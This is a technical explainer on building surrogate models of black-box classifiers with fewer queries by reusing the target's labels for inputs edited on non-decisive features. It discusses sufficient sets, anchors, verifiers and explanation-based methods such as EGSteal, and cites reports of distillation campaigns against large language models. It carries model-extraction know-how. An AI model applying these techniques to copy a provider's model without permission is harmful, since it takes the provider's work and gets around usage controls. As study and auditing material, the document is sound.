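# Generating Extra Training Samples for Surrogate Models by Editing Non-Decisive Input Features

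## Surrogate models and the cost of queries

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that imitates another model, the target. Its builder usually cannot look inside the target and can only send it inputs and collect the answers. Each of these queries may incur a fee, take time, or draw the attention of the company that runs the target. The builder trains the surrogate on the resulting pairs of input and answer, so the number of queries ordinarily determines the size of the training set. The builder can create more training examples without more queries by changing the parts of an input that played no role in the target's answer and giving the changed input the same answer.

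A lender's classifier might read five fields of a loan application (missed payments in the past year, income, loan amount, years at the current address, and whether the applicant prefers contact by phone, email or post) and return "approve" or "refuse". Someone building a surrogate model submits an application with four missed payments and a preference for email, and the classifier returns "refuse". If contact preference has no effect on the output, the same application with "phone" or "post" would also be refused, so one query yields three labelled examples. If the classifier refuses everyone with more than three missed payments, then income, loan amount and years at the current address make no difference for this applicant either, and the builder could vary them all together to get hundreds of labelled examples from the same query. These features are non-decisive for this application, although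 income may well decide the outcome for an applicant with no missed payments.

Each extra example saves a query but may have the wrong label, because the builder doesn't know the lender's rule and has to guess which fields didn't affect the decision. If the classifier approves anyone who earns above 200,000, whatever their payment record, then some of the manufactured refusals are wrong, and the surrogate still learns from them.

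The builder in this example has black-box access, which means seeing the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights, code or training data. The query budget is the number of inputs the builder may send. The type of output varies by service. A hard label is the predicted class alone ("refuse"), and a soft label is the full list of class probabilities (refuse 0.93, approve 0.07). *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks that copy image classifiers, adds explanations, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. Earlier experiments cited in the review got better surrogates from probabilities than from labels, and better ones still from explanations. But soft labels are harder to reuse for edited inputs. For example, changing the applicant's income might lower the probability of refusal from 0.93 to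 0.88, which would leave the hard label correct but make the soft label slightly wrong.

Editing inputs in this way resembles ordinary data augmentation, in which someone training a classifier alters the training inputs and keeps their labels, but the builder of a surrogate has to preserve the answer of one particular model. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) uses ordinary augmentation, applying random crops and mirror images when training classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Keeping the labels is safe there because a mirrored frog is still a frog. It may not be safe for a surrogate, because the model being copied may well classify the mirrored frog as a cat.

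### Accuracy and fidelity

A surrogate can do well in two different senses. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which it is right about the task. Fidelity is the share on which it predicts the same class as the target, errors included. Write $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the surrogate, and $y_i$ for the true answer to input $x_i$. Over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big),\qquad \text{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big),$$

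where $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Ten past borrowers are enough to pull the two apart. Five repaid their loans and five defaulted. The target and two surrogates predict as follows:

| Borrower | What happened | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | repay | default | default |
| 2, 3, 4 | repaid | repay | repay | repay |
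| 5 | repaid | default | default | repay |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | defaulted | default | default | default |
| 10 | defaulted | repay | repay | default |

The target is right about eight of the ten borrowers and wrong about borrowers 5 and 10. Surrogate A makes the same two errors and one more, so its accuracy is 7 in 10 and its fidelity is 9 in 10. Surrogate B is wrong only about borrower 1, so its accuracy is 9 in 10 and it would be better for lending decisions. But it disagrees with the target on three borrowers, so its fidelity is 7 in 10 and it is a worse copy than A.

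A surrogate's accuracy and fidelity differ only because the target makes mistakes on the test set. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report both, and they consider a surrogate's accuracy meaningful only alongside the target's. Many papers omit fidelity, which makes it harder to judge reused labels, because the builder reuses the target's answers whether or not they are correct.

Fidelity also depends on the test inputs and on how consistently the target labels them. Moshruba and Parsa measured agreement on ordinary test images and random noise. One of their targets was a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Their version converts each image into pulses at random, so the same image can get different labels each time it is queried. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single query returned the network's most frequent label for an input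 about 99.7% of the time for test images and only 63.6% of the time for noise. Those figures cap the average agreement that any surrogate could reach. A single answer from such a target is also an unreliable label for a dozen edited inputs, particularly if the edits have made them look strange.

### Who builds surrogates, and why

The obvious motive for training a surrogate is to copy a commercial model. Cloud companies sell predictions through an interface that exposes only inputs and outputs, typically charging per query, and a customer who trains a good surrogate can stop paying. Researchers call this model stealing or model extraction, and most of them call the surrogate a "substitute". Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. The field began with simple classifiers and has since spread. *A Systematic Survey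 of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on language models, graph neural networks (which classify networks of linked items) and components of self-driving cars. Oliynyk and colleagues consider the evidence outside image classification still scattered and decline to draw general conclusions about method from it.

Companies that run large language models now report such copying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes them to three other AI laboratories. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, of 30 September 2026, describes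 an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with the first activity in early July. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defences had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, based on what the company calls early evidence. These are the companies' own accounts, and they involve pages of generated text, which give a copier much more information than a classifier's labels.

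A second motive is to prepare attacks on the target. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier err. Crafting one is easiest with full access to the model. An attacker without that access can craft it on a surrogate and hope that it makes the target err too. For this purpose, having close decision boundaries (where the prediction switches from one class to another) matters more than how often the two models agree overall. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, found that hard labels were enough to train an accurate surrogate, while probabilities improved the transfer of adversarial examples.

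An auditor may have the same access to a model as someone trying to steal it. A regulator who suspects that a lender penalises certain postcodes could train a small decision tree on the lender's answers and then read the tree. Fidelity matters most in such an audit, because a surrogate that corrected the lender's errors would hide what the regulator was looking for. Zhao and colleagues mention security auditing when discussing attacks that recover a network's exact weights, and they judge those attacks impractical for large networks.

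In knowledge distillation, a non-adversarial use of surrogate models, an engineer compresses a large network (the teacher) by training a small one (the student) on its outputs. The student is cheaper to run. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the engineer often has access to the teacher's internals and original training data. Queries then require little more than computing time, so there is little reason to limit them.

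### Where the queries go

Juuti and colleagues give three reasons why an attacker wants to send few queries: to avoid detection by a provider that monitors traffic, to spend less money, and to need few natural inputs. Rate limits may also cap the number of queries. An auditor shares at least the second and third reasons.

The limit on queries hardly matters for very simple targets. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, so each probability it returns gives an equation in the unknown weights. According to Zhao and colleagues, one to four queries per weight are usually enough to solve for the weights exactly. At that rate, a lender's model with twenty weights would take at most eighty queries, and edited samples would be unnecessary. The limit starts to matter when a model is too complicated to solve, and the source of the inputs then matters a good deal.

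Zhao and colleagues report that surrogates typically reach the highest fidelity when the attacker queries the target with real data similar to its training data, such as past loan applications for a lender's model or photographs of road signs for a sign classifier. Each query uses one real example, until the attacker runs out of examples or reaches the query limit. How similar the data are varies between experiments. In some, the researchers split one dataset, train the target on one half and give the other half to the attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues treat this as access to the original data, which makes the attack easier than using independently collected data, and they warn against comparing results between the two settings.

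A builder who has no such data can query the sign classifier with unrelated public data, such as holiday photographs. The classifier still has to assign every photograph to one of its classes, and these labels reveal something about where its boundaries lie. Each query again labels one existing picture, but the builder often needs more queries because the pictures come from the wrong part of the input space. Active learning methods help the builder choose the pictures whose labels are likely to be most informative.

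Synthetic data requires more queries than any other source. The builder trains a generator, a second network that produces artificial inputs, alongside the surrogate, and uses queries to improve the generator as well as to label its inputs. To improve it, the builder wants to know how the target's output changes when an input changes slightly, which black-box access doesn't reveal directly. MAZE, one of the methods that Zhao and colleagues review, estimates this by nudging an input in many random directions and comparing the target's outputs, which takes one query per nudge.

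Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues examined used fewer than 50,000 queries, and most papers used between 0.01 and 1 query per example in the target's training set. Attacks without real data usually needed millions of queries, or at least 100 per training example. For a target trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is at least five million queries. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand predictions, an attack on this target would cost $50 at one query per training image and $5,000 at 100.

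Oliynyk and colleagues note that a published query budget is the most that the researchers allowed themselves, and that the surrogate may have stopped improving well before they reached it. They also advise counting any queries that label a validation set, the examples on which a builder checks progress. Checking edited samples adds to the count too, because a builder has to send some of the samples to the target to find out how many reused labels are wrong.

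Zhao and colleagues formulate the problem of saving queries as a choice of which inputs to send. Given a budget $B$, the builder looks for the set $Q$ of at most $B$ inputs whose answers carry the most information about the target. Reusing labels does not change that choice because it begins after the answers arrive. In principle, a builder can therefore combine it with real, unrelated or synthetic inputs, and with any method for selecting them.

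Jacobian-based augmentation, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2017, also makes new inputs from old ones. As Juuti and colleagues describe it, the method shifts every feature of a labelled input by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the surrogate's error. But it queries the target for a label for each new input instead of reusing a label the builder already has. In Moshruba and Parsa's runs, 100 starting images had led to 102,400 queries after ten rounds of doubling.

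## What it means for a feature not to decide

In the loan example, four missed payments settled the refusal, so the builder could vary income, loan amount and the other fields freely. A sufficient set is a set of features whose values settle the target's answer in this way. Let an input $x$ have $d$ features, let $S$ be some of them, and write $x_S$ for the values of $x$ on $S$. The set $S$ is sufficient for the target $f$ at $x$ if

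$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S.$$

The non-decisive features are those outside $S$. A builder can change any or all of them to any permitted values, and the target will still return the original label.

The set of all $d$ features is always sufficient, but it leaves no features to change. Researchers therefore look for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose any feature. For the refused applicant, the number of missed payments is sufficient on its own, unless the lender makes an exception for high earners. In that case the builder must also keep the applicant's income fixed.

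The idea comes from logic. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a minimal sufficient set together with its values a "sufficient reason", and they credit earlier work that called it a PI-explanation. PI stands for prime implicant, the logician's term for a shortest condition that guarantees a result. Many papers on neural networks prefer "abductive explanation", which *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) gives as a synonym.

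Darwiche and Hirth illustrate sufficient reasons with a college that admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are low. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam with the previous application, and the exam with the work experience. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and some have a very large number.

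Some features inside a sufficient set may also be able to change without changing the decision. *Logic for Explainable AI* describes a patient whose weight doesn't matter to a classifier because she has diabetes and blood type A. A more general reason for the same decision is that she has diabetes and her blood type is neither AB nor O, so type B would have led to the same result. Similarly, the loan applicant could have missed six payments instead of four and received the same decision. The definition above doesn't allow for these changes because it fixes the exact values.

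### A worked example

For example, a target might have four yes-or-no features, A, B, C and D, and return 1 if (A and B) or C holds, and 0 otherwise. The builder queries the input A = B = C = 1, D = 0 and gets the label 1. Both {C} and {A, B} are sufficient, because C = 1 guarantees the label whatever the other three features are, and A = B = 1 guarantees it whatever C and D are.

| Features changed | New input (A, B, C, D) | Target's label |
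|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A builder who tested the features one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, and would then get wrong labels by changing A and C together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for explaining neural networks, states as a proposition that two features may be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical". A feature is therefore "non-decisive" only relative to one chosen sufficient set. The builder can change A, B and D if C is kept, or C and D if A and B are kept. Every feature can change under one choice or the other, but changing all four at once gives 0, 0, 0, 1, which the target labels 0.

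The example also shows how many labels a sufficient set can provide. Keeping C covers eight inputs, and keeping A and B covers four, two of which also have C = 1. Together they cover ten inputs, which are all the inputs this target labels 1. So a builder who somehow knew both sufficient sets would have correct labels for ten of the sixteen possible inputs after one query. The other six match the queried input on neither set, so the builder would still have to query them.

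### When the label only probably holds

Suppose that the builder keeps only A = 1 and draws the other three features by tossing fair coins. The label stays 1 unless B and C both come up 0, so it survives in three cases out of four. {A} is not a sufficient set, but it is nearly one, and a builder who can tolerate some wrong labels may settle for that. In the probabilistic version of the definition, $S$ is sufficient up to an error $\delta$ if

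$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(z)=f(x)\,\big|\,z_S=x_S\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the free features come. {A} satisfies this with $\delta = 1/4$. If the builder makes edited samples by drawing from the same $\mathcal{D}$, then $\delta$ is also a ceiling on the expected flip rate, the share of edited samples on which the target would give another label than the reused one.

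In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) study this version for yes-or-no features set by fair coin tosses. Their $\delta$ is the probability of keeping the label, which is written as $1-\delta$ here. They argue that the exact version is too strict for images. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering a small region of a picture, for example with a specially designed patch. An exact sufficient set must rule out every such patch, so it will cover a large part of the picture even if the object is small.

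The probability that the label stays the same depends heavily on how the builder draws the free features. Suppose again that A = 1, but B and C are each 1 in one record out of ten, independently of each other. The label then stays the same with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$. If they are each 1 in nine records out of ten, the probability is 0.99. If every record has exactly one of them equal to 1, the label never changes. Calling {A} "75% sufficient" is therefore meaningful only if we add that B and C came from coin tosses.

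Keeping more features can also make the label less likely to stay the same, which never happens in the exact version. For the same target, the input A = 0, B = C = 1 also has the label 1. If the builder keeps none of the features and sets each one by a coin toss, the label stays 1 with probability 5/8. If the builder keeps A = 0 and tosses for the other two, the label stays 1 only when C = 1, which has probability 1/2.

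### Anchors

The best-known practical form of the probabilistic version is the anchor, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Anchors* (2018) to explain single predictions of any model. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies and that keeps the model's prediction with at least a chosen probability, 0.95 in their experiments, when the rest of the input varies. In the review "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" form an anchor because the model nearly always predicts "positive" for sentences that contain both. An anchor's precision is the probability that it keeps the prediction, and its coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule.

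Ribeiro and colleagues drew the free part differently for each type of data. In text, they replaced the free words with words of the same grammatical type, favouring similar ones. In tables, they fixed the conditions in the rule and took the rest of the row as a whole from real data, so the free fields stayed consistent with one another. In images, they kept some regions and laid another picture over the rest. An image network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence for pictures of a dog's face under water or on a human body. They admit that such images are unrealistic, and *GANchors* (2019) used a generative model to fill in the free part instead, because the original composites don't represent the classifier's training data.

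To find an anchor, their algorithm starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy it and calling the model on each. That takes seconds to minutes when calls are unlimited, but every call would count against a builder's query budget. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, gives a sufficient sample size for a single check of this sort. With $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random samples, a test can distinguish a set that keeps the label with some target probability from one that falls short by at least $\gamma$, and be right at least two times in three. Telling 95% from 85% would take 220 queries for one candidate set and one input.

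Anchors remained precise on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues found anchors for three kinds of model on three tables (incomes, reoffending after prison, and loans) and applied them to unseen rows. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, so labels reused for real rows that satisfied the anchor would have been wrong for 0.3% to 6.6% of them on average. Coverage was much lower, from 1.1% to 28.6% of rows. These error rates are for real rows, and a builder who fills in the free fields some other way could see quite different ones.

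Inputs near a decision boundary have few features that can be edited. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. The anchor for this prediction fixed nine of his twelve fields, so only the type of employer, capital gains and working hours could be edited.

Anchors can also contradict each other, which exact sufficient sets cannot do. If a new input agrees with one queried input on a sufficient set and with another queried input on a different sufficient set, the target must have given both queried inputs the same label. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reran the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues on the same three tables and in every case found anchors with different predictions that applied to the same inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues had thought such conflicts would be unlikely in practice. In a surrogate's training set, such a conflict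 can give one input two opposite reused labels.

### Features that only look free

A feature can decide the target model's answer even if it has no bearing on the true one. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in medical photographs, because dermatologists tend to put a ruler next to a growth they already suspect. A ruler doesn't make a growth malignant, but if someone building a surrogate erased the ruler and kept the label "cancer", the label could easily differ from the target's answer for the edited photograph.

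The main experiment in the same paper shows that human judgement about which parts of an input matter is no safer. Carter and colleagues tested three types of network common at the time, trained on CIFAR-10, using sufficient input subsets, a method from *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Such a subset is a minimal set of pixels from which the model still predicts the class with a chosen confidence when a neutral value replaces all the other pixels. The search repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the model's confidence least. On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, were enough for 99% confidence.

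They then kept the 5% of pixels that the search had masked last in every test image, and compared the networks' accuracy on full images, on these pixels and on random pixels:

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people who looked at 100 of the reduced images classified 19.2% correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people on full images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. New networks trained only on the selected pixels did almost as well as networks trained on full images, so the patterns carry over to new pictures. However, a trained network had picked the pixels, so the selection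 may have revealed something about the class. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of an image's pixels, often along the borders, to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, the decisive pixels were mostly on the plate and the table. A builder who assumed the background could be edited freely would be changing the pixels the network relied on.

These subsets are not sufficient sets in the sense used here, because the experiment tested them only with the other 95% of the image left blank. The label might change if a different photograph filled that area. The subsets were also specific to one network, since one ResNet18 classified its own reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with the same design and training data reached only 25.8% on them.

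A feature that the target never uses is free for every input. In the worked example, this is true of D but not of A, since changing A flips the label at A = B = 1, C = 0. Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction between their problem and feature selection, which looks for variables that matter across all inputs. A builder who edited only never-used features would make few mistakes but would get few extra examples from each query. With C = 1, changing D alone yields one extra example, while changing any combination of A, B and D yields seven.

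A small gradient doesn't make a feature free either. The gradient measures how fast the target's score changes when a feature moves slightly. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns under 30,000. For an applicant who earns 50,000, a slightly higher or lower income changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, but an edit to 20,000 flips the answer. A feature with a nonzero gradient can also be free. Suppose a target returns 1 whenever $3u+10v$ exceeds 5, with $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1. At $v=1$, the gradient for $u$ is 3, but the score is at least 10 whatever $u$ is, so $u$ is free. In their ImageNet experiments, Carter and colleagues used gradients only to decide the order in which to mask pixels, and checked on the network itself that the resulting subset was enough. Importance scores, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, need the same kind of check.

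### How hard it is to find a sufficient set

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the standard way to find a minimal sufficient set, which starts with all the features and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a program called a verifier checks whether any combination of values for the features freed so far, plus the new one, could change the label. If none can, the new feature stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the set. In the worked example, starting with A frees A and B, cannot free C, frees D, and returns {C}. Starting with C frees C, cannot free A or B, and returns {A, B}. The result depends on the order and is minimal, but not necessarily the smallest possible.

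Finding the smallest set is much harder. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ candidate sets, and checking one exactly, in the probabilistic version, means counting over all the values that the free features can take. Wäldchen and colleagues (2021) prove that deciding whether a set of a given size exists is complete for the class NP^PP, which combines the difficulties of searching and counting and lies, in their words, "beyond the scope of conventional computing". Sampling avoids the exact count if sets that narrowly miss the required probability are acceptable, but the search is still hard. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The best possible guarantee is therefore hardly better than the factor of $d$ achieved by keeping every feature.

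This result covers the worst case, and a builder rarely needs the smallest set. The computation needed for one check matters more in practice, and it depends on the type of model. Checks are easy for decision trees. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds every feature in at least one minimal sufficient set, in time proportional to the number of features multiplied by the square of the tree's size. Counting the minimal sets that contain a given feature is intractable even for trees. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) shows that for naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers, a computer can at least verify a proposed set quickly. For random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, the paper proves only a weaker upper bound on the difficulty.

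In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature can only move the answer in one direction. For example, a higher income never hurts an applicant. This lets a builder with black-box access check whether a set of fields guarantees a refusal with one query, by keeping those fields fixed and setting every other field to its most favourable value. If the lender still refuses, no other values of the free fields can lead to approval. Going through the five fields one at a time would take five queries and yield a guaranteed sufficient set. But the builder would have to know that the lender's model is monotonic and in which direction each field moves the answer.

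Neural networks need a verifier with access to the weights. VeriX, a widely used method, makes one verification call per feature, so the number of calls per image grew from 100 to 2,500 when *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested it on digit images enlarged from 10×10 to 50×50 pixels. The experiment used a small network, with two layers of 50 units, to limit time-outs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the search by working on a smaller, simplified network built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, but still describes scalability as "a major challenge".

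Boumazouza and colleagues report some of the latest figures. Their method, FAME, calculates a cautious bound on the joint effect of many features, so it can free them in batches without the one-at-a-time mistake. They compared VERIX+, an improved VeriX, on its own and after a first pass with FAME, on MNIST digits and German road signs (GTSRB):

| Network | Features kept, VERIX+ alone | Seconds | Features kept, FAME then VERIX+ | Seconds |
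|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 224 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 114 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 138.1 |

The combination was faster on all four networks and found smaller sets on three. Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on a ResNet for CIFAR-10, and believe that these are the first formal explanations of such a complex network. However, the guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.05 per pixel for the digits and 0.01 for the road signs, which is 5% and 1% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even with changes this small, 224 of the 784 pixels had to stay fixed for the fully connected digit network. A builder who wants to replace part of an image outright needs a guarantee over the full range of values, which is how *Bound Propagation meets Constraint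 Simplification* defines an explanation. The full range includes many more ways the label could change.

These verifiers cannot run on a target whose weights are hidden. A builder can run one on the surrogate, but Boumazouza and colleagues warn that a guarantee proved on a surrogate may not hold for the target. Outside special cases such as monotonic targets, the builder has to estimate which features are free.

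## Locating the non-decisive part with importance scores

In practice, builders estimate this by ranking features instead of searching for a sufficient set. An explanation method gives each feature an importance score, and the builder treats the lowest-ranked features as non-decisive. This takes far less computation than a proof, since one pass through a network can be enough to score every feature. But each score describes a single feature, so even accurate scores don't guarantee that changing all the lowest-ranked features at once will leave the model's output the same.

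Some services return an explanation with each answer, and the builder can use its scores directly. Otherwise the builder can compute scores on the surrogate, whose weights are open to inspection, or do without scores and choose features at random. Random choice works better than one might expect. If an input has 30 features, three of which form a sufficient set, a builder who edits three features at random misses all the decisive ones with probability

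$$\frac{27}{30}\cdot\frac{26}{29}\cdot\frac{25}{28}\approx 0.72.$$

On average, at least 72% of the reused labels would be right, but with nine edited features this lower bound falls to 33%. A ranking is worth using only if it yields a higher share of correct labels.

### Explanations returned by the target

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) lists machine-learning platforms from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google that use the explanation methods LIME or SHAP. When such a platform explains an answer, the builder uses one query, even if the provider has to run the model many times to compute the explanation.

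*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) assumes a service of this kind for molecules. Its method, EGSteal, copies a graph neural network that classifies molecules, each represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. For each query, the builder gets a label and one importance score per node. In most of the paper's experiments, the scores come from Graph-CAM.

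A graph neural network holds a list of numbers for each node, and each layer updates the list using the lists of the node's neighbours. Let $F_{k,v}$ be the $k$-th number of node $v$ after the last layer, and $|V|$ the number of nodes. Graph-CAM then takes three steps. It averages each number over all nodes (pooling), multiplies the averages by the classifier's weights $w_k^c$ for class $c$ to get the class score $y_c$, and applies the same weights to each node separately to get the node score $E_v$:

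$$e_k=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}F_{k,v},\qquad y_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,e_k,\qquad E_v=\sum_k w_k^c\,F_{k,v}.$$

Suppose a molecule is a chain of four atoms, each described by two numbers, and the target model classifies it as either "toxic", with weights (1, −1), or "harmless", with weights (−1, 1).

| Atom | First number | Second number | Graph-CAM score for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
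| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The class score for "toxic" is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the score for "harmless" is −0.5, so the target returns "toxic". Atoms 1 and 2 raise the "toxic" score, and atoms 3 and 4 lower it.

Graph-CAM's node scores average to exactly the class score, so they account for all of it. However, this split holds only for the numbers the network computed with all four atoms present. If the builder deletes atom 4, atom 3 loses a neighbour and gets new numbers. In a three-layer network like the one Ma and colleagues use, the numbers of atoms 1 and 2 can change too. Graph-CAM also scores only the predicted class, while the label depends on a comparison between classes, so a low-scoring node can still decide the label.

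Other methods would rank the same four atoms differently. Ma and colleagues calculate gradient scores at the last layer by setting negative gradients to zero and taking the length of the resulting vector. If a network averages the nodes right after the last layer, every node gets the same score (0.25 in the example), because each has the same weight in the average. Gradients taken at an earlier layer can differ between nodes.

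Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients in place of the classifier's weights, so it also works when the classifier is more complicated than a weighted sum. It then sets negative scores to zero. The four atoms get scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so atoms 3 and 4 are tied. The tie hardly matters for seeing what drove the decision, but anyone looking for the least important atom has to choose between them arbitrarily.

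GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges. GNNExplainer runs a new search for every graph, adjusting a weight on each edge to find a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. PGExplainer trains a second network to predict such weights, so it can explain new graphs without searching again. To get node scores from PGExplainer, Ma and colleagues average the scores of each node's edges. An atom with one bond that scores 1 and three that score 0 gets 0.25 and ranks below an atom whose only bond scores 0.3, so the builder could delete the atom with the most important bond in the molecule.

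LIME and SHAP work for any type of model. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the importance scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to those already known, over all possible orders of adding features.

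Oksuz and colleagues show LIME and SHAP explanations for one input to a decision tree that predicts a crop from seven soil and weather measurements. LIME ranked humidity, potassium and phosphorus highest, while SHAP gave only potassium and humidity any influence. Someone building a surrogate would therefore edit phosphorus freely if they relied on SHAP, but would probably leave it alone if they relied on LIME. Oksuz and colleagues instead edit the top-ranked features to cross a decision boundary, for example by lowering humidity from 91.71 to 88.49, and then query the target again for the new label.

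### How many nodes to treat as non-decisive

A ranking does not show where the decisive features end. Ma and colleagues settle this with a fixed share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their set of non-decisive nodes is

$$V_S=\{v:\operatorname{rank}(E_v)\le\alpha\,|V|\},$$

where rank 1 is the lowest score. In the example above, $\alpha=0.5$ selects atoms 3 and 4. EGSteal then changes the graph around the selected nodes and reuses the label.

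The same share applies to every graph, however many nodes its label depends on, so it can be too large or too small. In the previous section, one man's anchor fixed nine of his twelve fields. With $\alpha=0.5$, a builder would treat six of the twelve as non-decisive, and at least three of those six would belong to the anchor. For an applicant whom the lender refuses on missed payments alone, the same $\alpha$ would leave many free fields unused.

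Ma and colleagues report the best fidelity with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3, in an experiment on a single dataset, but it is unclear what $\alpha$ means there. It could be the share of each graph's nodes that may be edited, or it could be what they call the "data augmentation ratio", under which $Q$ queries yield $\alpha Q$ edited graphs. Their appendix describes the $\alpha$ in this experiment as the proportion of augmented samples, which fits the second meaning. Suppose the builder has queried 1,000 graphs and sets $\alpha=0.2$. Under the first meaning, the builder may edit a fifth of the nodes in each graph and can make any number of edited graphs. Under the second, the builder adds 200 edited graphs, and the share of nodes open to editing is unknown. The published algorithm doesn't settle the question, because it makes a fixed number of edited graphs from every queried one, which implies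 a ratio of at least 1. The reported range is therefore weak evidence about how much of a graph a builder can safely edit.

### Explanations computed on the surrogate

Many services return only a label. The builder can still compute importance scores on the surrogate without querying the target, but these scores explain the surrogate's decisions rather than those of the target, which supplied the reused label.

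The mismatch is likely to be worst early on, when labels are scarce and extra training samples are most valuable. A surrogate trained on a hundred labelled pictures can fit them using any detail that happens to separate the classes, such as the grass behind the frogs. An accurate explanation of that surrogate would highlight the grass, and the builder would wrongly conclude that the frog is non-decisive. With more labels, the surrogate has to use features that work more widely, and its explanations may come to resemble the target's.

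*Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a method for copying image classifiers from hard labels, includes example pictures in which the surrogate's Grad-CAM maps highlight the wrong areas early in training and move towards the target's maps later. The method allows for such errors by sending erased pictures back to the target for a new label. The maps still carried some information. On CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries, the surrogate reached 80.47% accuracy with erasures guided by the map, 77.11% with random erasures and 76.12% with no erasures. But the guided erasures aimed at the decisive area, so the comparison doesn't show that the rest of the picture could be changed freely.

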